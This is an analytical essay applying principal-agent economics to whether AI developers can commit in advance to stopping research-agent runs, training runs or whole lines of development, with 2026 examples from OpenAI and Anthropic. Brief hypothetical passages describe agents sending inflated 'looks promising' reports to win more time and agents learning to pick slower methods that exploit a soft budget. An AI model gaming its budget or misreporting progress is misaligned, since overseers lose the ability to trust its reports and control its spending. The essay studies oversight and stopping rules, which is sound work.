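# Can AI developers commit in advance to stopping their research agents?

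## What a stopping rule is, and when keeping it takes commitment

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, now delegate part of their own research to those models. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments, or searches for a result, over many steps and with little human direction. Economists have long studied the delegation of this kind of work, and many economic models imply that whoever delegates it should decide before it starts when it must stop, and keep to that decision. An AI developer may not be able to keep to it, because rivals, investors and the large amount of computing power it has paid for in advance will often give it reasons to continue.

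### Research agents in late 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large run in the first week of September 2026. The company set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million award. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. The group that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Nearly 100 agents had earlier settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

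OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer outside the company, estimated it at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, and he calculated the Navier–Stokes share from a total of $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells. The unreleased model that the agents used may cost more or less to run than Astra, so his estimate is only a rough check on the executives' figure.

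Most agent work is smaller and more routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the highest daily bills had reached $23,000, and OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's paper of that title. Much of this work is coding, troubleshooting and monitoring experiments. High-level planning is still a very small part of it, so many of these systems are only partly research agents.

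People can still end the work. OpenAI writes that humans "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Staff also stepped in repeatedly during the Navier–Stokes effort. After seeing the result on fluids without viscosity, they moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave the agents that result to build on, and later switched them to a newer version of the model. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any condition set in advance under which it would have given up.

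### Principals, agents and cutoffs

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out. Here the developer is the principal and an AI system is the agent. A run is one continuous piece of work by an agent or a training process, with a start, a budget and an end.

A homeowner hires a driller to look for water. The homeowner is the principal, the driller is the agent and the borehole is the run. The driller may choose the drill bit and the speed without asking, but may not move to another part of the garden. An agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without asking the principal. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents had wide discretion over which arguments to try, while OpenAI's staff chose the problem and which version each group received.

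A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before a run begins, under which the run must end. Suppose the homeowner thinks it 80% likely that there is water under the garden and that, if there is, each twenty metres of drilling has an even chance of reaching it. Each dry stretch makes water less likely, so the homeowner's belief falls to 67% after twenty dry metres, 50% after forty, 33% after sixty and 20% after eighty. The next stretch then has a one-in-ten chance of success. If a stretch costs $2,000 and a working well is worth $20,000, that stretch would only break even on average, and any after it would lose money. The homeowner tells the driller to stop at eighty metres. The cutoff, the level of belief in success below which the stopping rule ends the run, is 20%.

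This rule is easy to keep because the homeowner still doesn't want to drill deeper after repeating the calculation at eighty metres.

The case changes if the driller works harder on the early stretches when he believes the money will end at eighty metres. When he gets there without finding water, he offers the next stretch for $1,000, because the rig is already in place. A one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 well is worth $2,000, so the homeowner would like to accept. But if the driller expects the homeowner to accept, he has less reason to work hard at the start. The homeowner may do better overall by being known as someone who refuses such offers, even though refusing this one loses money. That takes commitment power, the ability to make a promise and keep it even when one would rather not.

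The stopping rules that AI developers publish are mostly triggered by signs of danger, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer systems, and seldom by fading hopes of success, as the driller's rule is. They also differ in who is tempted to break them. In the usual economic account, the agent wants to continue at the principal's expense. A developer that has promised to stop for safety's sake is a principal that may itself want to continue, while people outside the company bear part of the risk. Nobody inside the arrangement then has a clear interest in enforcing the rule.

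### Three levels at which a developer can stop

A developer can promise to end one agent's run, halt a training run, or pause a whole line of development.

Ending one agent's run means stopping a single attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains one of the few public rules for doing this. Automated monitors watch the company's most capable models while they use tools, both in training and in other work. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has some force because the teams are expected to pause even if they are unsure. Its weaknesses are that they are only "expected to" pause, and that they include researchers whose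 own work may be stopped. The rule also doesn't cover a run that is safe but making no progress, which the economists' cutoff addresses.

Training creates or changes a model. In a reinforcement-learning run, which is one stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to its scores. Halting such a run can delay a product and every later model that would have built on the trained model. OpenAI paused some of this training for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

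At the third level, a developer stops making a whole class of systems more capable, across all runs and products. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) promised, as OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling here means training models with ever more computing power. OpenAI also commits to slowing or stopping work on systems that it finds it cannot safeguard. Neither promise is a stopping rule in the strict sense, because neither sets a condition that an outsider could check. OpenAI will decide when the need has arisen, under whatever pressures it feels at the time.

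A halt at one level can have little effect on the level above. When OpenAI put its Astra models under tighter security in August 2026, individual Astra runs stopped or shrank. In the reinforcement-learning work that the company analysed, computing for Astra fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

Public promises exist mostly at the second and third levels. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most such risk management is voluntary, and it applies to models rather than single runs. The record of kept and broken promises therefore covers training and releasing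 models, so conclusions about one agent's run rest partly on analogy.

The analogy could make a commitment to stop a single run look either harder or easier to keep than it is. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). For a company of that size, a run as expensive as the Navier–Stokes effort would use about three hours' worth of that spending, so abandoning one should be far easier than halting the training of a flagship model. But a single run starts and ends out of public view. Outsiders would rarely learn that a developer had let one continue past its limit, so the developer would lose little by doing it.

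### Commitment and prudence

A halt shows commitment only if the developer would have preferred to continue when the halt was due. If the developer wanted to stop anyway, the halt shows prudence. OpenAI's staff took agents off the other Millennium problems because Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so nobody had to hold them to the decision. Similarly, the homeowner who stops at eighty metres because going further is no longer worth the money shows prudence, while the one who turns down the cheap extra stretch shows commitment.

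This test is hard to apply because outsiders cannot see what a company would have preferred. The cost of a halt is a poor guide to that preference, because companies pay large sums for things they want. OpenAI reports that its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but a developer that has just discovered a security failure may want very much to stop. Better evidence would be a rule that the developer published before the trouble began, whose condition had clearly been met, and signs that senior people wanted to continue or that rivals were gaining ground in the meantime. If the developer still stopped, commitment is the natural explanation.

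Failures are easier to spot, but some are ambiguous. A developer that continues after its stopping condition is met has broken its promise. If it rewrites the condition shortly before it would apply, it hasn't broken the promise, but it may have made the change to avoid stopping. It may also have learned that the original condition measured the wrong thing. The timing of the change and the company's stated reasons help distinguish these two cases, though not always conclusively.

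A careful developer that stops gladly when it sees a danger gets no credit for commitment under this test, which is narrower than a test of safety. Such a developer may be just as safe as a committed one, as long as its judgement is good and it is under little pressure. But governments and customers who are asked to rely on a promise need to know what the developer will do under heavy pressure, and they learn little about that from a halt it was happy to make.

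### The pressures against halting

People inside the companies speak most openly about pressure from rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, among them Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Companies also have revenue to protect. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to the end of September 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic when it first sold shares to the public in November, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a long halt would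 threaten the growth they paid for. Anthropic has also promised at least $475 billion for future cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little it uses. Such commitments favor continuing, even if the company follows the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs (money that no decision can recover), because a month of training on machines it must pay for anyway costs little extra, and leaving them idle saves little. Staff morale is the hardest of these pressures to measure. The 1,386 signatures suggest that many employees would welcome a slowdown that every company joined, but they do not show how staff would react if only their own employer stopped.

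Anthropic does have some room to pause, however. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, enough to survive a pause of some months. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could defend a costly halt on those grounds. But Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow the whole field on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it automates AI research.

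Rivalry can also prompt a single run. OpenAI began its work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, the day its researchers heard rumours that two of the problems had been solved. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that OpenAI had been curious whether its own could do the same.

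## A model in which the principal has no wish to move the cutoff

*Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo 2016) studies a principal whose agent wants to continue experimenting for too long. Under certain assumptions, the principal never wants to change its best stopping rule, so the power to commit adds nothing. An AI developer that met those assumptions could trust itself to stop an agent's run on time.

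### The set-up

Guo, an economist at Northwestern University, gives in-house innovation and research grants as examples of the problem. The principal supplies a steady flow of some resource, such as money or staff time. At every moment the agent divides it between a safe task with a known return and a risky project of unknown quality. A good project produces successes at random, at an average rate λ (lambda) when the agent puts everything into it, and a bad project never produces any. The principal sees every success and how the agent divides the resource.

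The two parties would agree about what to do if they knew whether the project was good. They disagree about how long to keep trying to find out, because the agent values a success more highly. If a success is worth h and the safe task yields s per unit of time, the project's net benefit-cost ratio, η (eta), is (λh − s)/s. Guo assumes that η is higher for the agent than for the principal, perhaps because a success would advance the agent's career or because the principal has other good uses for the resource.

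The agent also has a prior that the principal doesn't know, which is the probability it gives at the start to the project being good. This private knowledge is the reason to leave the agent some discretion. But the principal can't ask for the prior and set the time limit accordingly, because a pessimistic agent would claim to be optimistic to get more time.

Guo rules out payments, so the principal can influence the agent only by limiting what the agent may do. This assumption suits AI agents, which work without wages. Guo also assumes that the principal has full commitment power.

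The principal could in theory announce a rule with a different response to every sequence of successes. Guo shows that only two features of a plan matter to either party. One is the amount of the resource that the plan spends on the project if the project is good, written w₁, and the other is the amount it spends if the project is bad, written w₀. Later spending counts for less in both amounts. A party that believes the project is good with probability θ (theta) ranks plans by θ·η·w₁ − (1 − θ)·w₀. The principal then has to decide which pairs of w₁ and w₀ the agent may choose from.

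If the agent's possible priors are suitably distributed, the principal's best rule is simple. Agents with low priors decide for themselves and stop when they no longer think the project is worthwhile. All agents with priors above a certain level face the same limit. The principal updates an estimate of the project's chances using only public information, and orders a stop when the estimate falls to a fixed cutoff. Without a success, the estimate falls at a known rate, so the rule works as a deadline.

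A success raises the estimate and so extends the deadline. In the basic model, a single success proves that the project is good, which removes the deadline. If bad projects can also succeed occasionally, each success only extends it. Guo's lecture slides on the paper mention Google Wave, a heavily funded messaging product that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed a goal set by the company's executives.

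### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier if the project ends at its first success. Suppose a lab gives a research agent a problem that the agent's methods may or may not be able to solve. If they can, the agent has about a 10% chance of solving it on any given day, so λ = 0.1. In thousands of dollars, each day of work costs c = 2 and a solution is worth R = 100 to the lab. The agent weighs the daily cost as the lab does, but its training makes it act as if a solution were worth 200. The agent's prior probability that its methods can solve the problem is either 0.4 or 0.7, and the lab thinks the two are equally likely.

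If p is the prior, the belief after t days without a solution is

p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

Here e^(−λt) is the probability that a solvable problem is still unsolved after t days. The numerator is therefore the probability that the problem is solvable but not yet solved. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the problem can't be solved.

One more day costs c and brings an expected gain of λ·p(t)·R. The run should stop when λ·p(t)·R = c, because the belief p(t) keeps falling until a solution arrives, so once a day's expected gain is below c, every later day's will be too. The lab's cutoff is therefore p = c/(λR) = 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. The agent's is 0.1, because it values a solution twice as much.

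These beliefs determine the stopping days. An agent with a prior of 0.7 starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the problem is solvable, and at the lab's cutoff the odds are 1 to 4. The odds have to fall by a factor of 9.33, which takes ln(9.33)/0.1 = 22.3 days. The other figures come from the same calculation.

| | Pessimistic agent (prior 0.4) | Optimistic agent (prior 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | day 17.9 | day 30.4 |
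| Lab's choice, if it knew the prior | day 9.8 | day 22.3 |
| Result under a 22.3-day deadline | day 17.9 | day 22.3 |

Impatience need not change the rule. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) models a project that also ends at its first success, in which both parties prefer earlier payoffs to later ones. Its formula for the principal's preferred stopping time reduces to λ·p·R = c, if R is the value of a success minus the value of the safe alternative, and c is what the safe alternative would earn in a day. In Guo's model, the project continues after a success, and one success reveals that more will follow. This makes it worth trying for longer, so a patient principal sets a lower cutoff, equal to r/(r + (λ + r)·η), where r is the rate at which the principal discounts the future.

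### Why the lab leaves the deadline alone

Suppose the lab announces a deadline of 22.3 days and no solution appears. Both kinds of agent keep working until day 17.9, so the lab can't tell which it has and must average its estimate over the two. That average reaches 0.2 on day 15.9 and falls to 0.17 just before day 17.9.

On these numbers, the lab does slightly better to wait two days past day 15.9, the apparent stopping point. In that time a pessimistic agent will give up and an optimistic one will carry on, so the lab will find out which it has. If the agent is still working after day 17.9, the lab knows that the agent's prior was 0.7 and raises its estimate from 0.17 to 0.28. The estimate then declines, reaching 0.2 on day 22.3.

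When the deadline arrives, the lab and the agent both believe that the problem has a 20% chance of being solvable. The agent would still like another eight days. The lab would only break even on the next day, with an expected gain of 2 and a cost of 2, and would lose money on any day after that. It already knows that it has the optimistic agent, so it would learn nothing from a plea for more time, and it stops the run willingly.

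Economists call such a rule time-consistent, because its author never wishes to change it. Guo's definition covers every situation that can arise while both parties follow the rule. In each of them, a principal free to design a new rule, using everything it had learned, would keep the old one. Assuming full commitment helps Guo find the best rule that any principal could announce. That rule proves to be time-consistent, so a principal without commitment power would follow it too.

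When a pessimistic agent gives up on day 17.9, the lab learns that it should have ended the run on day 9.8, but by then it can't recover the eight days. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) explains the logic with an example about timing.

In the paper's example, put into round numbers, a principal must act once in the next ten hours. The right moment is equally likely to fall at any point in that period. Only an adviser knows when it is, and the adviser wants the principal to act one hour late. The principal's best plan is to act when the adviser speaks, or at hour nine if the adviser has not spoken by then. If the adviser speaks at hour five, the principal realises that the right moment was hour four, and the best remaining option is to act at once. If the adviser has not spoken by hour nine, the right moment lies between hours eight and ten, so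 acting at nine is the best guess. The principal never has a reason to depart from the plan, even though it has made no binding promise.

A deadline that the principal is happy to keep can still end a project that it would have continued with better information. Suppose that the lab's optimistic agents are equally likely to have a prior of 0.6 or 0.8, instead of all having a prior of 0.7. The average is unchanged, so the best deadline for them is still day 22.3. On that day, an agent with a prior of 0.8 still gives the problem a 30% chance of being solvable, and if the lab knew this, it would fund the run until day 27.7. An agent with a prior of 0.6 is down to 14%, and the lab would have preferred to stop it on day 17.9. Both ask for more time, but the lab can't tell them apart, and on average they are no longer worth funding. This is a small example of Guo's general finding that pessimistic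 agents run for longer than the principal would like, while the most optimistic ones have to stop too soon.

### Where commitment would still help

In the example with priors of 0.4 and 0.7, a lab with commitment power could do better than the simple deadline. It could offer the agent a choice between stopping on day 14.1 and continuing to day 22.3, with no right to quit in between. A pessimistic agent would rather stop a little early than work far past the point where it loses hope, so it would choose day 14.1, which is much closer to the 9.8 days the lab wants.

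The offer fails without commitment, though. A pessimistic agent could choose the longer run and then ask on day 17.9 to be released from the rest of it. The lab would learn from the request that the problem had only a 10% chance of being solvable, and it would gladly agree. Knowing this, the agent would never choose the shorter run.

Guo's condition on the spread of priors excludes cases like this one. It fails if the number of possible agents drops steeply as their priors rise, as when there is a cluster of pessimists and then a gap. The condition is easiest to meet when the two parties nearly agree. For instance, if the priors are spread evenly, it holds whenever the agent's benefit-cost ratio is no more than twice the principal's. A developer that knows its agents are either very hopeful or very doubtful about a problem, with little in between, may therefore benefit from commitment even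 though Guo's principal does not.

### Which versions of the model keep the property

Guo shows that the same kind of rule remains optimal and time-consistent when the evidence is less clear-cut. This holds when bad projects sometimes succeed, and for a broad family of random processes called Lévy processes, in which evidence may arrive in jumps, as a continuous noisy signal, or both. The condition on the spread of priors still applies. In the slides, Guo also describes a version in which the principal can pay the agent, but claims time consistency only for the versions without payments.

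The result depends on the agent wanting to continue for longer than the principal does. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that Guo also studied an agent that wants to stop sooner, and found that the best rule is then time-inconsistent. In the worked example, if the agent acts as though a solution were worth only 50, it will want to quit when its belief reaches 0.4. At that belief, another day brings the lab an expected gain of 4 for a cost of 2, so the lab would like to order the agent back to work. An agent that expects this has good reason to hide how hopeful it still is. The lab can use the agent's knowledge only if it promises to let some agents stop earlier than it would like, and it will be tempted to break that promise.

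*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) finds the same asymmetry in ordinary business decisions. In one example, a chief executive decides when to close a struggling plant, advised by a local manager who would rather close it later. In another, a product manager is too eager to launch. The principal in the paper's model can't commit in advance and relies on the agent's advice. If the agent favours delay, the principal still does as well as it would with full commitment, because once the agent recommends acting, the principal can't go back and act earlier. If the agent favours haste, the principal can always wait a little longer after hearing the advice. The agent foresees this, and its advice becomes less informative.

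Chen and Liu reach a similar conclusion for a principal with even less control, who can neither pay the agent nor order it to stop. This principal has private information about how much a success is worth to the agent, and can influence the agent only by choosing what to reveal and when. The principal can carry out the best policy without commitment power if the agent would run past the principal's preferred stopping time anyway, but needs that power if the agent would stop before then.

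A developer therefore needs to know whether its agent tends to keep spending on hopeless approaches or to give up on hard problems too early. The first case is easier. In the second, which perhaps arises because training rewarded quick answers, the developer would want to break its promise. The same developer might well have agents of both kinds.

Guo's deadline also comes from good news that fails to arrive. Hörner and Skrzypacz contrast models of this kind with those in which the only possible news is bad. In the latter, each quiet day makes the project look better, and the best plan is to continue until bad news arrives. Developers' published safety rules mostly have this second form. A long quiet period gives the developer no reason to stop, and any bad news may arrive when the developer's hopes are highest. Guo's basic model is therefore more informative about the wasteful run than about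 the dangerous one.

### How well the assumptions fit an AI developer

Guo's principal can see what the agent is doing and can make it stop. A developer can nearly do the same for a large and prominent run. For example, OpenAI's staff redirected agents during the Navier–Stokes effort. The earlier result on fluids without viscosity was somewhat like a success in Guo's model, since it drew more resources to the problem.

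The model fits everyday work less well. OpenAI's staff use too many agents to follow every run in detail, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic. Successes can also be hard to recognise. Halac, Kartik and Liu study a related model in *Contracts for Experimentation*, and their results still hold if only the agent observes a success, provided the agent can prove it. A mathematical proof meets that standard, but a report that an experiment "looks promising" doesn't, and an agent that gains time for every success has a reason to send such reports. A developer that wanted to use a sliding deadline would therefore have to decide in advance which results count as successes.

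Guo also assumes that the run harms no one outside the arrangement. The resource belongs to the principal, and using it costs the principal what the safe task would have earned. This account of the cost fits developers fairly well. When OpenAI cut back its Astra training, other models took up most of the freed computing, so continuing a run does use up a valuable resource. Prepaid computing may make a run cheaper than it looks, but a developer that knows this at the start will set a lower cutoff and have no more reason to move it later.

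Continuing to work is also no burden to an AI agent, so the developer doesn't need to reward it for continuing. AI agents therefore fit Guo's assumption better than most human researchers, who often do find continued work a burden. That burden changes the principal's problem. In Halac and colleagues' model, the agent's effort is burdensome and hidden, and the principal must motivate the agent through a contract that the principal can fully commit to. In McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022), the agent seeks approval for a project and can abandon the experiments. The best approval rule then depends on the whole history of the experiments, and its standard falls as they go on. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lies between these cases. The agent pays a single entry cost and nothing for each further period, and the principal can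 commit in advance to a stopping rule, for example because its budget is finite.

The model fits much less well when the run puts outsiders at risk. Suppose each day of the lab's run also creates a risk to the public that is worth 2, in the same units as the lab's own cost. The total cost of a day is then 4, and the run should stop at a belief of 0.4, which the optimistic agent reaches on day 12.5. But the lab bears only half of that cost. On day 12.5 it still expects to gain 4 for every 2 it spends, so it would prefer to run until day 22.3. A deadline of 22.3 days would be time-consistent for the lab but about ten days too long for everyone else. If the lab had promised the public to stop on day 12.5, it would need commitment power to keep that promise. The risk to the public may be close to zero for a search through mathematical arguments, in which case the lab's deadline is a good one,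 but for work on dangerous capabilities it could be much larger than the lab's own cost.

Finally, the values that Guo's principal places on a success and on the safe task stay the same from the first day to the last. This is the assumption that AI developers are least likely to meet. OpenAI took up the Millennium problems on the day its researchers heard rumours of a rival's success, which suggests how quickly a result can become more valuable to a developer. If that happens during a run, the developer would no longer choose the cutoff it announced.

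## When stopping is open to renegotiation

A rival can change the value of a result while a run is under way. In the example so far, the lab planned to stop the optimistic agent, whose prior was 0.7, on day 22.3. Suppose that on day 20 a competitor releases a product that makes the lab look slow, and a solution is now worth 150 to the lab instead of 100. (If the competitor had solved the same problem, the value would probably fall instead.) The lab's cutoff drops from 0.2 to 2/(0.1 × 150), or about 0.13, and without a solution its belief doesn't fall that low until day 27.2. So on day 22.3 the lab wants to continue, and the agent agrees because it would have chosen to stop on day 30.4 from the start.

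In the example, the lab expects to gain only $2,200 by continuing. The extra five days have a 7.7% chance of producing a solution, which makes them worth $11,500, and they cost about $9,300 on average.

Economists often compare a private decision with the choice of an imaginary planner who counts everybody's gains and losses. If the harm to outsiders from the last section is now 3 a day, each day of the run costs this planner 5. With a solution worth 100, the run should then stop when the belief falls to 0.5, on day 8.5. The planner has a reason to keep valuing a solution at 100 after the rival's release, because much of the extra 50 may be business that the lab would win back from its competitor, which is a gain to the lab but not to the world. A planner who counted the whole 150 would stop on day 15.4.

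| | Solution worth 100 | Solution worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, counting only its own costs | day 22.3 | day 27.2 |
| Planner, also counting harm of 3 a day | day 8.5 | day 15.4 |

If the lab extends the run from day 22.3 to day 27.2, it gains 2.2 and outsiders can expect to lose about 14.

The lab could allow for all this by announcing that it will stop on day 22.3, or on day 27.2 if a rival's release raises the value of a solution to 150. This rule is time-consistent because it prescribes what the lab will prefer in either case, and an honest lab would follow it exactly. But by the planner's first calculation, the rule ends the run 14 days too late in the first case and nearly 19 days too late in the second.

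### The soft budget constraint

A search for a proof becomes less attractive the longer it fails, but other projects become more attractive as they go on because less remains to be spent. Suppose a lab has spent 40 on a training run that needs another 10 to finish, and the finished model will bring in 15. Starting was a mistake, since the whole run costs 50. But the lab can't get the 40 back, so it loses 40 if it stops now and 35 if it finishes. It should therefore finish, and a threat to stop the run at this point isn't credible.

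A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that is raised when someone reaches it, because finishing then looks better than stopping. The economist János Kornai used the idea to explain why so many inefficient firms survived in socialist economies, which he attributed to managers knowing that the state would cover their losses. Most explanations of why the state did this were political, such as its wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a bank interested only in profit can end up doing the same.

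In their model, entrepreneurs ask a bank to fund projects that need one unit of capital per period. A good project finishes after one period. A poor one takes two and isn't worth its total cost. The bank can't tell them apart at the start. By the time it can, it has already spent the first unit, so it funds the second period if the finished project will return more than the second unit costs.

Entrepreneurs know the quality of their own projects. In the most important case, an entrepreneur with a poor project loses if the bank cuts her off partway but gains if she finishes, for instance in reputation. She therefore applies only if she expects the bank to pay twice. The bank will pay twice, so she applies, and the bank funds poor projects that a believable threat to stop after the first payment would have deterred. Similarly, the person who proposed the lab's training run might not have done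 so if she had expected the lab to abandon it after spending 40.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money between lenders. A bank with only one unit to lend has to bring in a second lender to finish a poor project. The second lender takes a share of the return and can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project, so the first has less reason to supervise it well, and the finished project is worth less. If this lowered the value of the lab's model from 15 to 8, say, nobody would pay the last 10. The threat to stop would then be credible, and people with poor projects wouldn't seek funding. But good projects that pay off slowly may also fail to get money, and Dewatripont and Maskin argue that dispersed lending puts too much weight on quick returns.

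A large AI developer resembles the single bank because it controls the computing power for the whole run. If it has paid for that power in advance, finishing costs it even less than the 10 in the example. The human researchers who propose runs are the people most likely to exploit this, since their standing may suffer if a project is stopped.

The model fits AI agents less well. If an agent loses nothing by being cut off, even a believable threat to stop gives it no reason to avoid a poor project, and the same is true of entrepreneurs in the model. But a soft budget may still affect how the agent works. If its training rewarded finished tasks, and the lab always added 10 units when the first 40 ran out, the agent could learn to choose a slow method that needs 50 over a quick one that needs 40. A lab that saw such an agent close to finishing would usually grant the extra 10, which would reinforce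 the habit.

Weak commitment can also end research too early. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study an investor who funds a project of uncertain quality, run by an entrepreneur who may spend the money on something else. In their model, funding stops sooner than it should whether or not the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. If the investor can see, funding also slows over time.

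An investor who sees the entrepreneur waste a payment knows that the project is still as promising as before, and will be willing to pay again. The entrepreneur then has little to fear from delay, so the investor must offer a larger share of the prize to get any work done. As hopes for the project fade, that share becomes too expensive and the investor stops early. An investor who can't see how the money is used grows more pessimistic with each payment that brings no success, whether or not the work was done. In an earlier version of the paper, Bergemann and Hege describe this as an implicit commitment to a finite funding horizon. They find that both sides can be better off when the investor sees less. This problem is milder for an AI developer, because an AI agent doesn't pocket its budget. Still, an early stop is weak evidence of commitment, because a principal who hasn't committed can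 stop early too.

### Contracts that both sides want to rewrite

When the lab extends the run to day 27.2, it changes the terms with the agent's agreement. Economists call this renegotiation, and call a contract renegotiation-proof if rewriting it will never be in the parties' joint interest. A clause forbidding changes doesn't help, because courts generally refuse to enforce it. Justice Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" when he struck down such a clause in New York in 1919 (quoted in Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026, *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*).

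Research contracts are especially exposed to renegotiation because they often rely on ending a project early. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a principal who can observe neither an agent's ability nor its effort. The principal offers one contract meant for able agents and another for weaker ones. The second must pay enough to keep a weak agent working, but an able agent could pose as weak and earn that pay more easily. Each extra period in the weak agent's contract makes posing more tempting. The principal therefore ends the weak agent's project earlier than its prospects justify, while the able agent's project runs for the efficient time.

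Suppose the weak agent's contract ends on day 15, but the project is worth pursuing until day 20. The agent showed that it was weak by choosing that contract, so by day 15 the early stop has served its purpose. Both sides would gain from five more days. Halac and colleagues assume the principal can commit to the end date, so it never extends the contract. Without that assumption, an able agent could foresee the extension and choose the weak agent's contract, and the scheme would fail. The lab's two-part offer in the last section failed in much the same way when the pessimistic agent could ask for release on day 17.9.

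A planned delay is just as fragile. *Delegating Learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2019) describes a company's board that wants to study an acquisition before buying and a manager who wants to buy at once. Only the manager sees the evidence. If the board bought as soon as the manager reported good news, the manager would report it immediately, whether or not there was any. So the board commits to wait after good news, and to wait less the later the news arrives. For example, news that arrives today might lead to a purchase in five days, and news that arrives tomorrow to a purchase four and a half days after that. Waiting one more day for real evidence then delays the purchase by only half a day. But once real good news has arrived, both sides know that they should buy, and both would like to skip the remaining delay. A manager who expected them to skip it would go back to inventing good news.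 A developer that imposes a waiting period between a successful safety test and a release would be similarly tempted to skip it once the test succeeds.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) showed in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* that renegotiation can weaken the incentive to work. Suppose a contractor earns $36,000 if a project succeeds and $4,000 if it fails, and hard work raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%. The contractor dislikes risk, so let satisfaction be the square root of pay in thousands of dollars, minus 2 if the contractor works hard.

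- Hard work gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 − 2 = 3.
- Coasting gives 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.

The contractor is just willing to work hard, and the employer then pays $28,000 on average.

Once the work is over, but before anyone knows the result, the gamble in the contract can no longer affect how hard the contractor works, so the employer can offer a flat $25,000 instead. The contractor likes this as much as the gamble, and the employer saves $3,000, so both gain if the employer adds a few dollars. But a contractor who expects the flat payment will coast, because coasting now gives 5 instead of 3. Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that the employer can't guarantee hard work. In their solution, the contractor works hard only some of the time, and the employer, not knowing whether the contractor did, offers a choice between safer and riskier pay.

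The result depends on who proposes the change. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that it holds in models where the principal proposes the change, while other economists found the opposite when the agent does. AI agents also have no wages to insure. But the same reasoning applies to a stopping date that improves the agent's behaviour early in a run and wastes a good opportunity at the end.

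### Arrangements that survive renegotiation

Some promises hold even though the principal can propose new terms. *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2014) gives the example of a seller who wants a buyer to spend 0.5 on preparing to use a product. Once the buyer has prepared, the seller's most profitable terms would make that preparation worth only 0.42 to the buyer, so a buyer who foresees this won't prepare. The seller therefore promises more generous terms in advance, under which a typical buyer receives about 5 units of the product instead of 4.

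The seller offers terms, the buyer places an order, and the seller may then respond with a new offer. Buyers protect themselves by randomly ordering either what they want or something less. The seller learns so little from the order that the original terms are still the best ones to offer. Evans and Reiche find that a plan survives renegotiation if the principal would choose it with a more pessimistic view of the agent than she held at the start. The plan also can't respond too sharply to what the agent knows. In this kind of contract, a principal without any power to commit can therefore keep a moderately generous promise, but not an extravagant one.

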